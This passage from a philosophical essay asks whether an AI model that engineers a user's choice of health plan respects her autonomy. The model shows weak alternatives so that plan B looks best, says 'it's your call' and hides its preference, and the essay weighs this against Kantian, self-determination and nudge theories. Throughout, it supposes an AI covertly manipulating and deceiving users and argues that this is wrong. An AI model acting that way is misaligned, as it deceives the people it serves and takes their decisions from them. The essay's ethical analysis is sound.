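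An experiment could check part of Korsgaard's test. Suppose the assistant adds a line saying that it chose the other two plans to make plan B look good, with a link to the full list. If the share of users picking plan B falls from 85% to 50%, the method relied heavily on their ignorance, and they could not have agreed to it. If the share stays at 85%, the case against the engineered choice is much weaker. The general notices seldom weakened defaults, but that result is little guide here because those notices didn't tell people that somebody had picked the alternatives for being unattractive.

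Korsgaard wouldn't need the experiment's results to judge the case. She thinks Kant's view condemns any attempt to control another person's reactions except by appealing to her reason, including withholding or stressing a detail to secure the reaction one wants. The engineered choice plainly fails this standard, but so does much ordinary tact.

Critics have objected that the test rules out harmless deceptions too. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler, 2012) describes a soldier coming home from Iraq who asks a friend to lure her husband to the airport with a made-up story, so that she can surprise him. The husband can't consent to a surprise he knows about, yet nobody seems to have wronged him. In *Respectful Lying* (2016), Strudler concludes that the possible consent condition is unworkable. He argues that a lie can respect a person's autonomy when the truth would undermine her choices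 and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think she has most reason to choose. *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (Kahn, 2014) argues that most such objections misunderstand the test and that its other implications are not so strange.

Even if Strudler is right about the airport case, it doesn't justify the assistant in hiding that it favours plan B. Telling the husband about the surprise would destroy it, whereas plan B will cover the same operations at the same price even if the user knows about the assistant's preference, and knowing would only make her less likely to pick it.

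An open recommendation passes the Kantian test because it works the same way when the user knows what the assistant is trying to do. It might lead 85% of users to choose plan B, as the engineered choice does, so the number of people an influence moves is a poor measure of whether that influence is respectful.

Some recommendations are still open to criticism. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors, distinguishes the view that paternalism is wrong because it stops people from acting as they wish from the view that it is wrong because it insults them by treating them as unable to run their own lives. The article favours the first view, which leaves little to object to if the user sees every plan and the assistant accepts a refusal. On the second view, an assistant that recommends plan B because it thinks the user is incapable of choosing would insult her even if it is open about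 its preference.

With requested steering, a user might tell the assistant in January that she always picks the cheapest plan and regrets it, and ask it to push her towards one with a low total cost when the time comes. By autumn, she may not notice how it does this, but she knew it would, she set the aim, and she can call it off. She might see the same three plans as a user whose choice was engineered, and give the same rating of 4.2, so a screenshot or questionnaire wouldn't show the difference. She has permitted only what she asked for. If the assistant promotes plan B because it thinks she should have more physiotherapy cover, it is engineering her choice.

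Korsgaard allows paternalistic lies to people who can't use their reason or whose reason is severely impaired. She adds that disagreeing with someone's decision is not evidence of such incapacity. The 60% of users who pass over plan B on the neutral list haven't shown that they need managing. Some may want to keep a doctor whom plan B doesn't cover.

### Why the feeling of choice is not enough

A designer who cares about felt autonomy might treat it as part of a user's welfare and add it to the benefits of her health plan. Suppose plan B is worth 10 points to her, the other plans on the full list are worth 8 each, the weak plans are worth 6 each, and the feeling of having chosen for herself is worth 2.

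| Version | Average value of the plan | Feeling of choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored choice, never discovered | 10.0 | 2 | 12.0 |
| Engineered choice | 9.4 | 2 | 11.4 |
| Neutral list | 8.8 | 2 | 10.8 |
| Enrolment without asking | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The ignored choice does best because everyone gets plan B and enjoys the feeling of having chosen it. Giving more weight to the feeling doesn't change this, because all three versions with a choice produce it equally. Even if the feeling were worth 20 points, the ignored choice would still beat the neutral list by 1.2.

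The designer could also award points for really deciding. With an award of 1.5 points, the neutral list would beat the ignored choice by 12.3 to 12. But if the other plans on the list were worth 7 points instead of 8, the neutral list would drop to 11.7 and the deception would score higher again. The award would therefore protect users from deception only when their mistakes lost them few points.

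Treating the user's decision as having authority means that the assistant may not take it over just because doing so would produce a better overall outcome. Korsgaard distinguishes two reasons for letting people run their own lives: that they are usually the best judges of their own good, which is a factual claim and often false, and that the lives are their own. She makes the same distinction about voting. Some people defend universal suffrage because they think the public chooses rulers wisely, while others say that everyone who has to live under a government is entitled to a say in choosing it. The assistant may well be better informed about health insurance than its user, which defeats the first reason for leaving the decision to her but not the second.

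A designer who cares only about welfare still has good reasons to avoid tricks. Users may find out and stop trusting the assistant, and it may be wrong about plan B. These reasons might be enough in practice to rule out offering a choice and then ignoring it. But unlike the user's claim to decide, they get weaker as an assistant gets better at predicting what suits people and at hiding what it does.

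### Can people choose autonomously when someone deceives them?

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss denied that manipulation and deception are wrong because they violate autonomy. Martin and Strudler summarise her argument as follows. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent her from making such a choice, so it doesn't undermine her autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason.

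Buss's argument fits the engineered choice well. The user compares three plans, sees that plan B has the lowest charges and the widest choice of hospitals, and picks it for those reasons. Everything she believes about the three plans may be true. She doesn't know about the plans the assistant left out, but everyone chooses with limited information, much of it from people who want something. If that were enough to defeat autonomy, hardly anyone would have it. Buss also doesn't have to approve of the assistant, since she accepts that deception is sometimes wrong.

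Martin and Strudler reply that a person's mistakes can make her choice less autonomous, and that deeper mistakes do so more. They make an exception for mistakes that are her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus's choice to sail for India was autonomous because he knew he might be wrong about the route. They contrast him with Cordelia in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, whom Buss also discusses. Cordelia falls in love with Johannes, who has deceived her about his feelings and means to abandon her. She has no way of knowing that she is taking that gamble. She has also come to trust him, and so has let the truth of her beliefs depend on him.

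A user who asks an assistant to search the market trusts it in a similar way. But under Martin and Strudler's principle, the loss of autonomy depends on how deep her mistake is, and hers may be quite shallow. Plan B is as good as she thinks, and 40 of the 85 users who pick it would have picked it anyway. Buss's argument therefore counts somewhat against the claim that an engineered choice is not the user's own.

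It has less force against the claim that the assistant had no right to engineer the choice. Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation violates autonomy only in the sense that it violates people's rights against interference, which are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. A woman whose vote is stolen can still judge the candidates well, but she has a complaint. Similarly, the user may have reasoned perfectly well about the three plans and still have a complaint.

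Anyone who holds this view has to say which right the assistant infringed. An insurer that sells only three plans doesn't wrong a customer by showing her only those three. The assistant is different because the user asked it to help her choose from everything available, and it let her think it had done so. Her complaint depends on what the assistant agreed to do as well as on what it showed her.

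### Nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a different defence of nudging in his 2019 paper *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*. He argues that many nudges give people reasons, whereas critics often say that nudges bypass people's reasoning. When an employer preselects a pension plan, staff can take this as a recommendation from someone who knows about pensions, and it is sensible to give that some weight. A person who goes along with the default may therefore be responding to evidence, even if she couldn't put it into words.

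Levy's argument is stronger in the case of the health plans than it may first appear. The assistant surrounds plan B with weak alternatives only when it has decided that plan B is best. If its judgment is good, the arrangement is evidence in favour of plan B, and a user who picks the plan that stands out will usually do well.

But she would have to know the assistant's habits to read the evidence correctly. Otherwise, she sees plan B beat two other plans and concludes that it beats the rest of the market. Her conclusion may be true, but it rests on a rigged comparison. Saying "it's your call" makes this worse because it suggests that the assistant has no favourite. She then has no reason to ask why it prefers plan B, and may never find out that it ranked the plans by cost when she cares most about keeping her doctor.

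An open recommendation provides the same evidence without these drawbacks. The user learns that a well-informed adviser favours plan B, and she can question or discount the advice. Levy's argument is a good reason not to condemn every default or every prominent position on a list. But it does little to justify the engineered choice, because the assistant could have stated any reason that the arrangement gives her.

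### Every presentation steers

Defenders of nudges also point out that nobody can present options without influencing the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation, who must give either the survival rate or the death rate, or give both and put one first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die.

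The point applies to the neutral list too, since it also has to come in some order. A different order might have led 30% or 55% of users to pick plan B. The 40% figure therefore does not show what users truly want, and the 45-point gap between it and 85% depends partly on which list one calls neutral. An assistant that can predict the effect of every order is in a more awkward position than the surgeon, because even if it shuffles the plans at random, it knows roughly how many people will end up in each.

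The encyclopedia's answer is a story about a man on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to shove a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Likewise, the fact that any list has some influence doesn't justify picking bad plans to make another look good.

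The story shows that influence isn't excused just because some influence is inevitable, but it doesn't show how to arrange a list. The idea of possible consent offers some guidance. The assistant can sort the plans by expected yearly cost, say that it has done so, and let the user re-sort them. Or it can put plan B at the top and say that it did so because it recommends that plan. Both arrangements steer users, but neither depends on hiding the assistant's reasons from them.

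This also keeps the Kantian position from being absurdly strict. According to the encyclopedia, if manipulation means any influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Few people would accept that. A user can knowingly agree to a list with a clear layout and a favourite at the top, even though neither is an argument.

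### Self-determination theory's own reply

Self-determination researchers can deny that an engineered choice satisfies their theory. Both groups average 4.2 on the questionnaire, but the theory also requires reflective endorsement, since *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* defines the opposite of autonomy as regulation without self-endorsement. The paper's account of autonomy support also sets a standard for the assistant's own conduct.

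The assistant does poorly by that standard. It offers a choice and avoids open pressure, but it hides its real reason for showing those three plans. Whether it takes the user's perspective, as a supporter should, depends on what that means. It has studied her records and perhaps worked out which weak plans would put her off most, which is how a good salesman takes his customer's perspective. A more demanding sense would require that what she cares about could change what the assistant recommends. One could test this by having users mention that they want to keep their doctor, and checking whether the assistant still promotes plan B when it doesn't cover that doctor.

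The theory's founders don't always make the more demanding sense clear. Sugden observes that Deci and Ryan often treat motivation as something some people do to others. In a 2000 paper, they say that motivation matters to managers, teachers, parents and others whose roles "involve mobilizing others to act". A teacher who takes her pupils' perspective to get them to do their maths homework has usually already decided that they should do it.

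Reflective endorsement is therefore the more promising part of the reply. To apply it, suppose that while the 85 users who picked plan B can still switch, the assistant shows them the full list and explains why it picked the weak plans and how much difference the arrangement made. Twenty-five switch to another plan. Forty keep plan B but object to how the assistant got them to pick it. The remaining 20 keep plan B and don't mind the method.

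The reply succeeds for the 25 who switch. They reported feeling autonomous, but on reflection they don't endorse what they did. So by the theory's own standard their choice was controlled, and the questionnaire failed to detect it.

The 40 who object are like the man who keeps his retirement account but resents the advertisement that primed him to open it. If autonomy only requires endorsing the action, they acted autonomously by the theory's standard, even though they feel that the assistant tricked them. If they must also accept what led them to act, they did not act autonomously, and the theory's conclusion matches Kant's.

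### A user who would approve of everything

The 20 users who don't mind the method are the hardest case. They endorse both the plan and the way the assistant led them to it, so the theory's test of reflective endorsement gives no reason to call their choice controlled. A defender of the assistant could add that it merely gave them what they would have asked for. Thaler and Sunstein similarly defend nudges as ways to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden notes that this closely resembles Deci and Ryan's appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection.

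Korsgaard would say that the assistant wronged these users too. She thinks the lying borrower wrongs the lender even if the lender wanted him to have the money and was planning to offer it. In her view, the lender is wronged because he had no chance to decide whether to contribute to the borrower's real purpose. The 20 users chose among three plans, but they had no chance to decide whether the assistant should narrow their options in order to promote one plan.

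In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes two concerns that help explain the disagreement. Nonalienation is roughly the concern that a person's life should fit her own deep commitments, and sovereignty is roughly the concern that she should have the last word on it. Enoch argues that what people would consent to can make a moral difference, despite principled reasons to think it can't. Such hypothetical consent seems much better suited to nonalienation than to sovereignty. If a user would approve of plan B and of how she came to choose it, then neither is alien to her. But just as a correct guess about her vote doesn't show that she voted, the fact that she would approve doesn't show that she had the last word.

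Self-determination theory is mainly about nonalienation, since it counts people as autonomous if they fully endorse what they do, even when they lack options. This is a reasonable way to define a psychological need, and nonalienation may well matter most for well-being. But then reflective endorsement alone can't explain what these 20 users lost. To object on their behalf, a self-determination researcher would have to add a moral claim about who is entitled to decide, which questionnaires and experiments can't establish.

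The assistant couldn't have relied on the approval of the 20 when it acted, because it didn't know who they were. It treated all 100 users the same way, including the 40 who would object and the 25 who would want another plan. The policy is hard to defend by pointing to the 20 when 65 of the other people it succeeds with would object or want another plan. This argument doesn't depend on whether the 20 lost anything worth worrying about. Some people will doubt that they did, and it seems odd to insist on a complaint for people who have none.

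A better assistant might predict each user's reaction and engineer the choice only for those who would approve. This would remove the objection about the other 65 and leave only the question of sovereignty. Predicting consent makes most sense when nobody can ask for it, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient. But this user is already talking to the assistant, which could ask her what she wants. If it guesses instead, it forecasts her answer when it could let her answer decide the matter.

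If she later learns how the assistant promoted plan B, says she is happy with that and asks it to do the same next year, it will have her permission to steer her then.
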